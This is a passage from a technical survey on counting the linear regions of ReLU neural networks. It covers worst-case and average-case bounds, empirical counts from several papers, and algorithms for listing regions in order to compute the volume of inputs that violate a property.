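Hinz later tightened the worst case for a single layer. Six hyperplanes in three dimensions make up to 42 cells. At most 38 of these can have at least three active neurons, but the earlier analysis allowed for all 42. Correcting this lowers the growth of the bound from 42^L to 38^L for layers of six neurons.

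Even with a perfect analysis of each layer, the bounds would still be somewhat loose, because they are computed as if the next layer could cut every cell as finely as possible at the same time. Hinz gives a small example where this is impossible. One input enters three neurons, max(0, 1 − x), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 2), which divide the line into four intervals. A neuron in the next layer would have to switch once in each interval to cut all four, and no weights achieve this. With the neurons a, b and c from the folding construction, however, a single second-layer neuron can cut all four intervals. Whether the bound can be reached depends on which side of its threshold each neuron is active, and with several inputs nobody has found an arrangement that always works.

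### Five inputs and six layers of fifty

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions and have become a standard test for verification tools, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For this architecture the results come to:

| Result | Regions |
|---|---|
| Upper bound 2^N | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound, Montúfar 2017 | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| Upper bound, Serra and colleagues | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
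| Lower bound, Serra and colleagues | 2.6 × 10³² |
| Lower bound, Montúfar and colleagues 2014 | 2.4 × 10³¹ |
| Lower bound, Arora and colleagues with the improved fold | 8.9 × 10¹² |
| For comparison: one layer of 300 neurons (exact) | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |

So the maximum lies between about 2.6 × 10³² and 1.8 × 10³⁸. The upper bound is roughly 690,000 times the lower bound, and the gap arises in the first five layers. Folding assigns ten neurons to each input, which makes 11⁵ = 161,051 pieces per layer. 50 hyperplanes in general position make 2,369,936, a little under 15 times as many. Over five layers, the gap grows to the fifth power of this ratio.

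The 2017 and 2018 upper bounds are equal here because the correction for neurons that are off never takes effect. In the recurrence, at most five neurons in a layer are off, so at least 45 are on, which is more than enough to carry five dimensions. The two bounds are equal whenever every layer before the last has at least 2d neurons. Hinz's refinement doesn't help here either, because it makes no difference once every layer has at least 3d neurons. The later improvements help when layers are narrow compared with the input, as in small image classifiers.

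### Narrow layers and many inputs

A narrow layer limits how many regions the later layers can add. If the first layer has a single neuron, all later cuts are parallel in the input space. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect, and it makes the maximum number of regions depend heavily on the order of the layers. If one of the six layers in the five-input network shrinks to two neurons, the upper bound is about 3 × 10³² when that layer is last, but only about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ when it is first, because all later layers then work in at most two dimensions.

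The effect is easiest to compute for two layers when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in either layer, because the bound then simplifies to r(n₁ + n₂, n₁). With 22 neurons in all, a layer of 4 followed by a layer of 18 allows at most 9,109 regions, while the reverse order allows at most 4,192,510. If there are more inputs than neurons in either layer, both before and after the change, moving a neuron from the first layer to the second always lowers this bound. With three layers, the same move can raise the bound. For four inputs, it rises from 46 for widths (4, 1, 1) to 47 for (3, 2, 1).

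When inputs outnumber neurons, a single layer allows more regions than any deeper arrangement of the same neurons. One layer of N neurons can then produce all 2^N on/off patterns. A deeper network can't, because when every neuron in the first layer is off, the second layer receives only zeros and has just one possible pattern. The table below compares three ways to arrange six neurons.

| Inputs | One layer of 6 (exact) | Two layers of 3 (at most) | Three layers of 2 (at most) |
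|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 27 |
| 2 | 22 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 42 | 30 |

Two layers of three neurons can reach 16 regions with one input, but with four or more inputs, a single layer of six is certain to allow more regions than they do. Serra and colleagues draw a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons that has 20 regions, out of at most 30. They also prove that, for L layers of equal width and at least as many inputs as neurons, the ratio of the deep network's maximum number of regions to the single layer's tends to zero as L grows.

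This doesn't contradict the folding construction, which needs several neurons per input in every layer. Computing an exact volume seems most feasible for networks with few inputs, and depth makes the worst-case number of regions in those networks grow very quickly.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The bound of Serra and colleagues is still the usual reference for given widths. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites it as the stronger successor to the 2^N bound. Researchers have recently focused mostly on other questions about the maximum.

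*Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) fixes the number of parameters instead of the widths. It proves that, for fixed d and L, the largest number of regions of a ReLU network with at most Λ weights and biases grows like Λ^(d⌈L/2⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The upper bound follows from the product bound, up to constant factors. Layer l contributes a factor of at most about n_l^d, and two neighbouring layers need n_l · n_{l+1} weights between them, so each pair contributes at most about Λ^d. If the number of layers is odd, the leftover layer can contribute another factor of Λ^d.

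Equal widths therefore use parameters inefficiently when L is odd. With two inputs and three layers, equal widths give growth like Λ³, while two wide layers with a narrow one between them give Λ⁴. For five inputs and six layers the exponent is 15, so at this growth rate every doubling of the parameters multiplies the maximum by 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Su and Liu mainly study a different architecture, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a function of one variable on each connection. If those functions are piecewise linear, the corresponding exponent is dL, which for six layers is twice the exponent of a ReLU network.

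Zanotti's bound on the number of convex pieces, given in the previous section, grows like m^(d+1) for m different affine functions. The best earlier result had an exponent of 2d. Zanotti also constructs functions that come close to the m^(d+1) rate, so the exponent can't be lowered further. But the bound helps little in forecasting R, because it requires counting the affine functions, and with generic weights there are about as many of them as there are regions.

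The converse problem is how large a network must be to produce a given function. Zanotti (2025), in *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in R2*, shows that two hidden layers are enough for any continuous piecewise affine function of two inputs, with a number of neurons proportional to the number of pieces. The pieces must be connected but need not be convex. This result does not bound the number of regions a given network can have.

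*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) covers networks with ternary weights, which take only three values, and gives explicit formulas for each layer of the 2014 folding construction.

### Applying the maximum to one trained network

An upper bound on the number of regions applies to every network with the given architecture, whatever its trained weights. For small networks, the bound can be enough to show that a list of all regions is short. With two inputs and two layers of six neurons, the bound is 22 × 22 = 484 regions.

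The five-input network can have 2.6 × 10³² regions, and a program that processed a billion regions per second would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ years to get through them. But reaching this number takes weights chosen by hand to fold the input as often as possible, and other weights give very few regions. If all weights are zero, for example, no neuron ever switches and the whole box is one region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe the same range, from a single region to a number that grows exponentially with depth, and point out that the extremes don't show where a typical network falls. Knowing the architecture alone, we can only place R between 1 and 1.8 × 10³⁸.

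The weights and the box narrow this range. Serra and colleagues note that if a layer's weight matrix has low rank, its rank can replace its width as a limit on the dimension. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) computes upper bounds for individual trained networks and compares them with the bound from the architecture. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the number of regions inside a sphere around a chosen input.

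A simple version of the bound for a box counts only the unstable neurons, those that are on for some inputs in the box and off for others. The other neurons make no cuts in the box, so if layer l has u_l unstable neurons, its factor in the product is at most r(u_l, d) instead of r(n_l, d). The bound still holds if u_l is overestimated, so we can count any neuron not proven stable as unstable. If a smaller box leaves ten unstable neurons in each of the six layers, each factor drops from 2,369,936 to 638, and the bound falls from 1.8 × 10³⁸ to about 6.7 × 10¹⁶. With five per layer, each factor is 2⁵ = 32, and the box contains at most 2³⁰ regions, or about 1.07 billion.

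## The number of regions networks have in practice

The architecture alone limits the five-input network with six layers of 50 neurons to between one and about 10³⁸ regions. In practice, a network's weights start as random numbers from a particular distribution, and training then adjusts them. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, by Hanin and Rolnick, shows that the average number of activation regions in such a network grows at most like the number of neurons to the power d, where d is the number of inputs, and hardly depends on how many layers the neurons form.

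### A bound on the average

Their Theorem 5 covers ReLU networks with one output and random weights and biases. No two connections may share a weight, so convolutional networks fall outside it. Take any cube in the input space whose sides are longer than a certain constant δ₀. Then

(expected number of activation regions that meet the cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (TN)^d / d!  if N ≥ d,

and the limit on the right is 2^N if N ≤ d. The expectation is an average over the random weights and biases. The theorem has four conditions:

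- The weights have a joint probability density, so no exact value (such as zero) has a positive probability.
- The biases have a density too, even once all the weights and any other biases are known.
- Gradients are moderate. There is a constant C_grad such that, for every neuron, every input x and every m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m. Here ∇z(x) is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to the network's input.
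- Biases are spread out. There is a constant C_bias such that the density of any k biases, given all the other weights and biases, never exceeds C_bias^k.

T and δ₀ depend only on C_grad and C_bias, so depth matters only if it makes these two constants larger. In a fully connected network with the usual starting weights (symmetric around zero, with variance 2 divided by the number of incoming connections), C_grad has an upper bound that depends only on the sum 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L. This sum is 0.12 for six layers of 50 neurons and 3.3 for ten layers of three neurons, the shape used in the folding construction. If the biases are independent, C_bias is the peak of their density.

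The cube can't be too small because every cube meets at least one region, so the number of regions per unit of volume would grow without limit as the cube shrank. The case N ≤ d adds almost nothing, since N neurons have at most 2^N patterns anyway.

### Why a neuron rarely switches many times

The reasoning is simplest with one input. Let s(x) be the weighted sum that reaches a neuron before it adds its bias b. The neuron switches wherever s(x) = −b. A new region can begin only where some neuron switches, so the number of regions between u and v is at most one more than the number of switching points there.

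A horizontal line at height −b crosses the graph of s many times only if the graph oscillates around that height. Since the bias is random, many crossings are likely only if the graph oscillates over a wide range of heights, which requires it to be steep.

We can turn this into a bound. Count how often the graph reaches each height, and integrate the count over all heights. The result is the total distance the graph travels up and down, which is the integral of |s′(x)| from u to v. The density of the bias is at most C_bias and the average of |s′(x)| is at most C_grad, so the expected number of crossings is at most C_bias · C_grad · (v − u). Over all neurons, this gives

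expected number of regions ≤ 1 + C_grad · C_bias · N · (v − u).

A neuron in the tenth layer has the same limit as one in the first, so under these conditions each layer adds to the number of regions instead of multiplying it.

The folding construction avoids this limit by using steep slopes. The first neuron of layer l receives 10.5 times a function that crosses from 0 to 1 or back 4^(l−1) times on the unit interval. The average absolute slope of this input is therefore 10.5 × 4^(l−1), which quadruples with every layer, so no single value of C_grad works for all depths.

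With several inputs, Hanin and Rolnick bound the expected number of regions by counting corners. The part of a region inside the cube is a polytope, so it has at least one corner. Each corner is a point on a k-dimensional face of the cube where k neurons switch at once, for some k, with k = d meaning the cube's interior. The regions that meet there differ only in those k neurons, so at most 2^k regions share the corner. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k neurons, and for each choice the expected number of corners is at most c^k times the total volume of the k-dimensional faces, where c is a constant. When N is much larger than d, the k = d term dominates the sum over k, and C(N, d) is close to N^d/d!.

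### From the bound to a forecast

The theorem does not give a value for T, which can be large. In their experiments, Hanin and Rolnick drew the initial biases from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001, whose density peaks at about 400. The one-input bound then allows about 400 · C_grad regions per neuron for each unit of length, but they counted only about one region per neuron along infinite lines.

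They estimate actual numbers with a less formal argument, which leaves no unknown constant but isn't a proof. With the usual initial weights, the gradient's components have the same variance in every layer, so a neuron in a late layer should add about as many regions on average as one in the first. A deep network should then have about as many regions over the whole input space as a single layer of N neurons, which is r(N, d), or roughly N^d/d!.

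It also concerns the whole input space, and the number of regions in one box depends on where the box lies. Multiplying all biases by the same positive number c scales the entire pattern of regions by c, which changes the number inside a fixed box but not the total. Very small biases put almost all the corners near the origin. For example, a single layer of 96 neurons with two inputs has 4,657 regions in the plane. With biases as small as those in the experiments, nearly all 96 lines pass within about a hundredth of the origin. Only about a fifth of these lines pass through the box where both inputs run from 1 to 2, and hardly any two of them cross inside it, so the box contains about 20 regions.

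If all biases are exactly zero, the theorem doesn't apply because no finite C_bias exists. Hanin and Rolnick prove separately that setting the biases to zero never increases the number of regions. In the single-layer example, it reduces the number from 4,657 to 192.

### Counts along lines and planes

Most of the experimental evidence comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with several hidden layers on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95% to 98%. In each of six runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a random training image. Before training, each line crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered over 20 epochs (passes through the training images),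 and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value throughout.

The later paper repeats the measurement on infinite planes through the origin and two training images, with five planes in each of ten runs. The count starts near N²/2, then dips and recovers, as before.

Recognising digits may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also tested tasks where more regions should help. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, so N = 96 and the predicted counts are 96 regions on a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 on a plane. In one task they replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which the network could learn only by memorising them. The number of regions on a line, averaged over 40 runs with 100 lines each, rose slightly with the share of random labels but stayed close to 96.

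In another task, a network with two inputs had to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions rose above 4,608 over 2,000 epochs. It rose further when there was more to memorise, except in the hardest version of the task, where training essentially failed. With 5,000 points, the number of regions stayed within a small multiple of its starting value at every learning rate tested, and changing the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

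The earlier paper also measures how far a typical input lies from the edge of its region, using 10,000 random points with the same average and spread as the MNIST images. During training, the distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. For 96 neurons that would be between 0.004 and 0.016, so a much smaller ball around a typical input would probably lie inside a single region. This matters for properties that concern only tiny changes to one input. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* gives an upper bound on the number of regions in such a ball. Computing the bound takes little time even where listing every region would be infeasible, because the running time for s layers of m neurons grows only like m²s.

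### Counts over the whole input space

Lines and planes are thin slices when the network has more than two inputs. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* reports complete counts for small networks with up to five inputs, trained to tell three clusters of points apart. With five inputs and 16 neurons per layer, the averages come very close to the number for a single layer with the same total of neurons:

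| Layers of 16 | Average count | One layer with the same neurons | Upper bound for the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

For four layers, the upper bound is nearly 450 million times the average count, while the forecast is less than twice the average. These figures are better evidence for the forecast than the slices are, because they cover the entire input space after training.

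The forecast is too high for narrow networks. Networks with five inputs and four layers of four neurons had 1,207 regions on average, compared with 6,885 for one layer of 16. The standard deviation for the narrow networks was 1,154, almost as large as the average, so the number of regions in one is a poor predictor of the number in another. For four layers of 16 neurons, the standard deviation was about a fifth of the average.

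The same paper shows that complete counts soon become impossible. For a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained on Californian house prices, the search stopped after 8 million regions. A single layer of that size has about 1.5 × 10¹² regions, so if the forecast is roughly right, the search found about five in every million of the network's regions.

Complete counts also exist for networks with 784 inputs, but only for those with very few neurons. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons in two layers. They trained ten networks for each of the 21 ways to divide the neurons between the layers, and counted every region in the box where each pixel is between 0 and 1. For the two hidden layers alone, their upper bound ranges from 23 regions, with one neuron in the first layer and 21 in the second,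 to 4,194,303, with 21 in the first and one in the second. This paper and its successor list the ten output units as a third layer, so the bounds they plot may be higher than these figures.

The counts lie below the bound, but they rise and fall with it as neurons move from one layer to the other. A narrow first layer keeps the number of regions low in trained networks too. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem adds nothing here, because with fewer neurons than inputs it only gives 2²² = 4,194,304.

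For the same networks, the bound that *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* computes from the trained weights also accounts for neurons that can't switch inside particular regions of the earlier layers. With 21 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, it closes 98.3% of the gap between the architecture's bound and the true count. With 8 to 16 neurons in the first layer, it closes at most 1%, so finding the number of regions in these more evenly divided networks still required counting them.

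### How much training changes the number

More recent counts show larger changes during training than the early experiments did. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, also used three layers of 32 neurons and random labels for random points in the plane. They counted all regions in the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1. Before training there were about 1,150, a quarter of the 4,608 that the forecast gives for the whole plane. After 50,000 epochs, the averages over five runs were:

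| Training points | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions in the box | 2,436 | 4,229 | 3,152 | 1,925 | 621 | 41 |

With 500 points, the number of regions nearly quadrupled. With 10,000 points, it fell to about 1/28 of its starting value, but those networks had failed to separate the two labels, so nobody would use them. Changing the initial weights or the training algorithm for 5,000 points raised the count at epoch 10,000 from 452 to 579 or 962, still below the starting value.

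The spread between runs may be unreliable because the five runs may have shared most of their starting weights. Before training, their region counts differed by only a few, although independent random weights should give a deep network noticeably different counts.

With three inputs, the box contained about 12,660 regions before training, while the forecast for the whole space was 96³/6 = 147,456. After 100 epochs of training, it contained 12,209 regions when the network was trained on 10,000 random points and 6,163 when it was trained on 100,000. In these experiments the forecast would have overestimated R for the box by a factor of ten or more, which errs on the safe side for planning a computation.

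Qi and colleagues also tested whether training can find functions with many pieces when the task requires them. They trained networks with one input and three layers of equal width to reproduce a function with a known number of pieces, to within 0.02 everywhere. The smallest network that succeeded had 108 neurons for four pieces and 144 for 16. None succeeded for 24 or 32 pieces, even with 192 neurons, the largest size tested. The maximum number of regions for one input doesn't rule out 32 pieces with as few as seven neurons. The result depends on the training method and the strict error limit, but it suggests that ordinary training doesn't readily find folded solutions.

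Other architectures can have different numbers of regions. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compares ordinary networks with networks that have skip connections, which are extra links past some of the layers. Over ten trials on each of four target functions, the networks with skip connections had more regions on average at every stage, even before training. Both types had the same number of neurons and the same upper bound, so one could not have predicted the difference from either figure. For maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several affine functions, the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites average-case results similar to those for ReLU networks.

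### How few is "few"?

The number of inputs is in the exponent of N^d/d!, so "surprisingly few" regions can still be an enormous number. For 300 neurons, a single layer has these totals:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 3 | 4.5 million |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The row for five inputs also gives the forecast for the network with six layers of 50 neurons, which is 2.0 × 10¹⁰ regions. A program would get through them in 20 seconds at a billion regions per second, or in about 230 days at a thousand per second. Storing one bit per neuron for every region would take about 750 gigabytes. A large computer could handle this, but with ten inputs even the typical number of regions is too large.

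For the 96-neuron MNIST networks, the theorem gives no useful limit. They have 784 inputs, so N is smaller than d and the bound is 2⁹⁶, or about 7.9 × 10²⁸. A single layer of 96 neurons with generic weights has that many regions in the whole input space. Three layers of 32 can't have quite as many, but the theorem doesn't imply that they have far fewer. The 96 regions on a line and the roughly 4,608 on a plane are compatible with a total of this size.

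We can use the region counts on slices to estimate how much computation some verification tasks need. If a property fixes all but two pixels of an image, the remaining inputs form a plane, and the network restricted to that plane is a ReLU network with two inputs. The violating volume is then an area, and the sum may have only a few thousand terms. So d in the forecast should be the number of inputs that the property leaves free.

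### What could make the forecast fail

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem allows weights that depend on each other, so in principle it also covers trained networks. But they point out that C_grad and C_bias may not stay small during training. Training can make a network steeper, which raises C_grad. It can also tie each bias closely to the other weights, which raises C_bias because the density of that bias, given everything else, then has a tall peak. Hanin and Rolnick believe C_grad stays bounded in very wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training, but they haven't checked all the details. For networks of ordinary width, the evidence is experimental.

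The theorem bounds the average number of regions over random networks, so even with good constants, a particular network could have many more. Since the number of regions is never negative, at most one random network in ten can have more than ten times the average.

Weights chosen by hand can give a network far more regions than forecast. Hanin and Rolnick show that a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth needs only 3n + 4 neurons, so 64 neurons are enough for about a million teeth. But most of the teeth disappeared when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases. Ordinary starting weights are therefore very unlikely to produce such a function.

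Training can preserve such a structure if the method forces it to. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes networks in which each layer computes a triangle-shaped function with two neurons. Training moves only the position of each triangle's peak, which determines the weights. Each layer doubles the number of regions wherever the peaks are, so 20 layers (40 neurons) always give 2²⁰ regions, or about a million. Forty ordinary random neurons with one input would give about 41. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because their weights can take only special combinations of values and so have no joint density.

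A supplier who wants to hinder verification could also add folding layers to make exact counting infeasible. Results about random weights would not rule this out.

### Worst case and typical case

The bounds from the architecture and the averages in this section differ by many orders of magnitude, but they don't contradict each other:

| Network | Largest possible number of regions | Typical number |
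|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, three layers of 32 | between 4.4 × 10⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁸ | about 4,600 (forecast) |
| 5 inputs, four layers of 16 | between 7.4 × 10¹² and 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁶ (counted) |
| 5 inputs, six layers of 50 | between 2.6 × 10³² and 1.8 × 10³⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ (forecast) |
| 784 inputs, one layer of 96 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ (exact) |

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) compares deep networks with shallow ones by the largest number of regions each can have. This maximum is also the figure to use for a guarantee about every network of a given size, such as a time limit that a verification service promises all its customers.

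The typical number of regions helps someone who has trained a network in the ordinary way decide whether to attempt an exact sum. An engineer whose network has five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons should expect a few million regions and can reasonably start listing them. If there are more regions than expected, the program runs longer or runs out of memory, but the volumes it has already computed are still correct and add up to a lower bound on the violating volume.

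## Listing the regions that can contain violations

Almost all of the 2^N on/off patterns correspond to empty regions, so a practical procedure has to find the patterns that occur without testing the rest. It can split the box one neuron at a time, move between neighboring regions across shared facets, or use a mixed-integer solver.

### Cutting the box neuron by neuron

This procedure processes the neurons in layer order and keeps a stack of convex pieces, which initially contains only the input box.

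1. Take the newest piece and the next neuron that has no recorded state there. Every neuron in the earlier layers already has a fixed state on the piece, so the pre-activation z is an affine function of the input.
2. Solve two linear programs to find the minimum and the maximum of z over the piece.
3. If the maximum is zero or less, record the neuron as off. If the maximum is positive and the minimum is zero or more, record it as on. If the minimum is negative and the maximum positive, cut the piece along z = 0 and put both parts on the stack.
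4. A piece with a recorded state for all N neurons is an activation region. Measure it, remove it and go on until the stack is empty.

Every unfinished piece contains at least one region, so no neuron has more than R pieces to test. The run therefore solves at most 2NR linear programs, each with d variables and at most N + 2d inequalities. Working on the newest piece first keeps memory use small. Each cut on the way down leaves one piece waiting, so at most N pieces wait at once. A neuron stuck at zero has a maximum of zero, so step 3 records it as off and doesn't create the duplicate regions described earlier.

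Some programs instead push the whole box through one layer before starting on the next. They must store every piece of a layer at once and finish no region until the last layer. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, call this delay the main drawback.

*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) gives algorithms that store a piece by its corners instead of its inequalities. A neuron then cuts a piece exactly when the neuron's pre-activation is positive at one corner and negative at another, so step 2 needs no linear program. If an edge joins a corner with pre-activation p < 0 to one with pre-activation q > 0, the new corner lies −p/(q − p) of the way from the first to the second. Finding the edges takes more work, because for each pair of corners a small mixed-integer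 program checks whether their midpoint can be written as a weighted average of the corners without using both of them. A box with five inputs has 32 corners and 496 pairs, but one with 20 inputs has over a million corners.

### A trace on the unit square

The first layer is the one from the earlier example on the unit square, and a second layer follows it:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

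k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1/2),  k₂ = max(0, h₁ − 1/4).

The output is y = k₁ + k₂, and the property is again that y never exceeds 1/2.

The first neuron's pre-activation runs from −1 to 1 over the square, so the procedure cuts along x₁ = x₂. The second neuron cuts both halves, which gives the four triangles. On each of them h₁ and h₂ are affine, and the second layer does the following:

| Triangle | Pre-activation of k₁ | Pre-activation of k₂ | Regions |
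|---|---|---|---|
| left | −1/2, always off | −1/4, always off | 1 |
| top | x₁ + x₂ − 3/2, cuts | −1/4, always off | 2 |
| bottom | x₁ − x₂ − 1/2, cuts | x₁ − x₂ − 1/4, cuts only the part where k₁ is off | 3 |
| right | 2x₁ − 3/2, cuts | x₁ − x₂ − 1/4, cuts both parts | 4 |

So R is 10, out of 16 possible patterns. The procedure tests the four neurons on 1, 2, 4 and 7 pieces respectively, for a total of 14 tests and 28 linear programs. The general limit of 2NR is 80.

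Only two of the ten regions contain violations. In the bottom triangle with k₁ and k₂ both on, y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − 3/4, which exceeds 1/2 where x₁ − x₂ > 5/8. The violating part is a triangle of area 9/256. In the right triangle with both on, y = 3x₁ − x₂ − 7/4, and the violating part is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 3/4) and (13/16, 3/16), which has area 18/256. Adding the two areas gives a violation rate of 27/256, or about 10.5%.

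### Walking across facets

Another way is to start from the region of any one input and look for its neighbours. Of the N inequalities that define a region, most are redundant, meaning that removing them would leave the region unchanged. Each inequality that is not redundant holds a facet, and across the facet lies another region. The walk goes as follows:

1. Put the pattern of the starting region in a queue and in a list of known patterns.
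2. Take a pattern from the queue and find the facets of its region.
3. For each facet, flip the state of the neuron that causes it. If the new pattern is not in the list, add it to the list and to the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* describes a test for finding a region's facets that solves one linear program per neuron. The program relaxes the neuron's inequality by 1 and finds the point that goes furthest in that direction while satisfying the region's other inequalities. If that point violates the original inequality, the inequality defines a facet. Otherwise, the other inequalities already imply it, and it is redundant. Testing N neurons in each of R regions takes NR linear programs.

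The walk reaches every region inside the box. Because the box is convex, a straight line between interior points of two regions stays inside it, and after a slight shift the line crosses one facet at a time. Xu and colleagues prove this for any closed convex search area.

The list of known patterns takes far more memory than the cutting procedure's stack. For the network with five inputs and 300 neurons, it could reach the 750 gigabytes estimated in the previous section. Xu and colleagues' version also stores every pattern it has found to be empty, because it finds neighbours by flipping each neuron in turn and testing the result.

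Step 3 needs some care in deep networks, because flipping a neuron in an early layer changes the affine formulas of all later layers. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by walking one layer at a time. Inside a region of the earlier layers (the parent region), the next layer's hyperplanes are fixed. The program walks through the cells they form, then repeats the walk inside each cell with the following layer.

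*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) turns this layered walk into a parallel program. Different parents don't overlap, so separate processors can work on them without finding the same region twice or sharing a list of known patterns. Each processor stores only the cells of its current parent. For every candidate cell, one linear program finds the largest ball that fits inside, and a geometric routine called Quickhull then computes all the facets and corners together.

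Quickhull's running time limits the method to a modest number of inputs. For a region with m inequalities in d inputs, Quickhull can take about m^⌊d/2⌋ steps, which is m² for five inputs and m⁵ for ten. Yarbrough and colleagues expect solving one linear program per neuron to become the better choice as d grows.

Hyperlyve also flips neurons together when they share a hyperplane. A walk that flips only one would fail in the six-neuron network from the earlier sections, where crossing the x₁-axis can switch several neurons at once. But the program discards a cell if the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it is below a small threshold, along with every region that later layers would have cut from that cell. One such cell has hardly any volume, but the losses could add up in a sum over millions of regions. Comparing the total with the volume of the box would show whether they matter.

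### The graph of neighbouring regions

The regions form a graph, with an edge between any two that share a facet. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* proves that, for generic weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth.

The proof counts facets. Let R be the number of regions in the whole space and F the number of facets between them. Each facet belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2F/R, and it is enough to show F ≤ dR. Without any neurons, R is 1 and F is 0. The proof then adds the neurons one at a time in layer order. Suppose the new neuron's switching surface consists of s flat parts separated by t ridges of dimension d − 2.

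- Each flat part cuts one region in two, so R grows by s.
- The s flat parts are new facets. Each ridge marks a place where the surface cuts an old facet in two, so F grows by s + t.
- The surface is itself a space of dimension d − 1 that the other neurons divide into s parts with t facets between them. By induction on the dimension, t ≤ (d − 1)s.

So whenever R grows by s, F grows by at most s + (d − 1)s = ds, and F ≤ dR still holds.

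In networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, regions had 9.80 facets on average, just under the limit of 10. For the network with 300 neurons, the theorem means that on average at least 290 of the 300 linear programs per region yield no facet, which helps explain why computing the facets together can be so much faster. The theorem covers the whole space. Inside a box, the faces of the box can add facets to a region. Some regions have many more neighbours than the average. In the paper's experiments on real data, regions that contained training inputs typically had more than 2d neighbours.

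The paper also shows that any region can be reached from any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^L facets, where m is the width of the widest layer. This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In the networks with about 5 million regions, no two regions were more than about 71 crossings apart. A walk that goes outward in rounds would therefore finish in about 71 rounds, and many processors could share the work of each round.

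### Leaving the search to a mixed-integer solver

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam count regions with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Each neuron has a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The neuron's output h and a second variable g satisfy

z = h − g,  0 ≤ h ≤ H·a,  0 ≤ g ≤ G·(1 − a),

where z is the pre-activation, and H and G are upper limits for z and −z in the box. If a = 1, then g must be 0 and h = z. If a = 0, then h must be 0 and g = −z. A solver can list every combination of the a variables for which some input in the box satisfies all the constraints.

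Where z is exactly 0, both values of a are allowed, so an input on the boundary would produce extra patterns. To prevent this double counting, Serra and colleagues add a variable t with the constraint

t ≤ h + M·(1 − a)

for every neuron, where M is a large number. The program maximises t and counts only the patterns for which t can be positive. For a neuron that is off, the constraint has no effect. For a neuron that is on, it requires a strictly positive output, which is the half-open convention from the first section. Flat activation regions can still pass, so we would have to test each pattern for full dimension before measuring its volume.

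The property is easy to add to the formulation as a constraint. If y must not exceed 1/2, the constraint t ≤ y − 1/2 leaves only patterns with at least one violating input. The solver then lists only the regions that contain violations, though in the worst case its search still takes time exponential in N.

### Shortening the list

The first way to shorten the list is to keep only the regions that meet the input box. Xu and colleagues show a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons that has 91 regions in the square from −1 to 1, only eight of which meet a smaller box inside the square. Before the walk begins, their program uses linear programs to find which hyperplanes pass through the box, then ignores the others. It repeats this screening inside every parent region.

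Bounds can do much of this screening without linear programs. We compute interval bounds in one pass through the network, starting from the limits of the box. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, we use the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the smallest value, we do the reverse. If the interval for a pre-activation doesn't contain zero, the neuron is stable, and the search can fix its state for the entire box.

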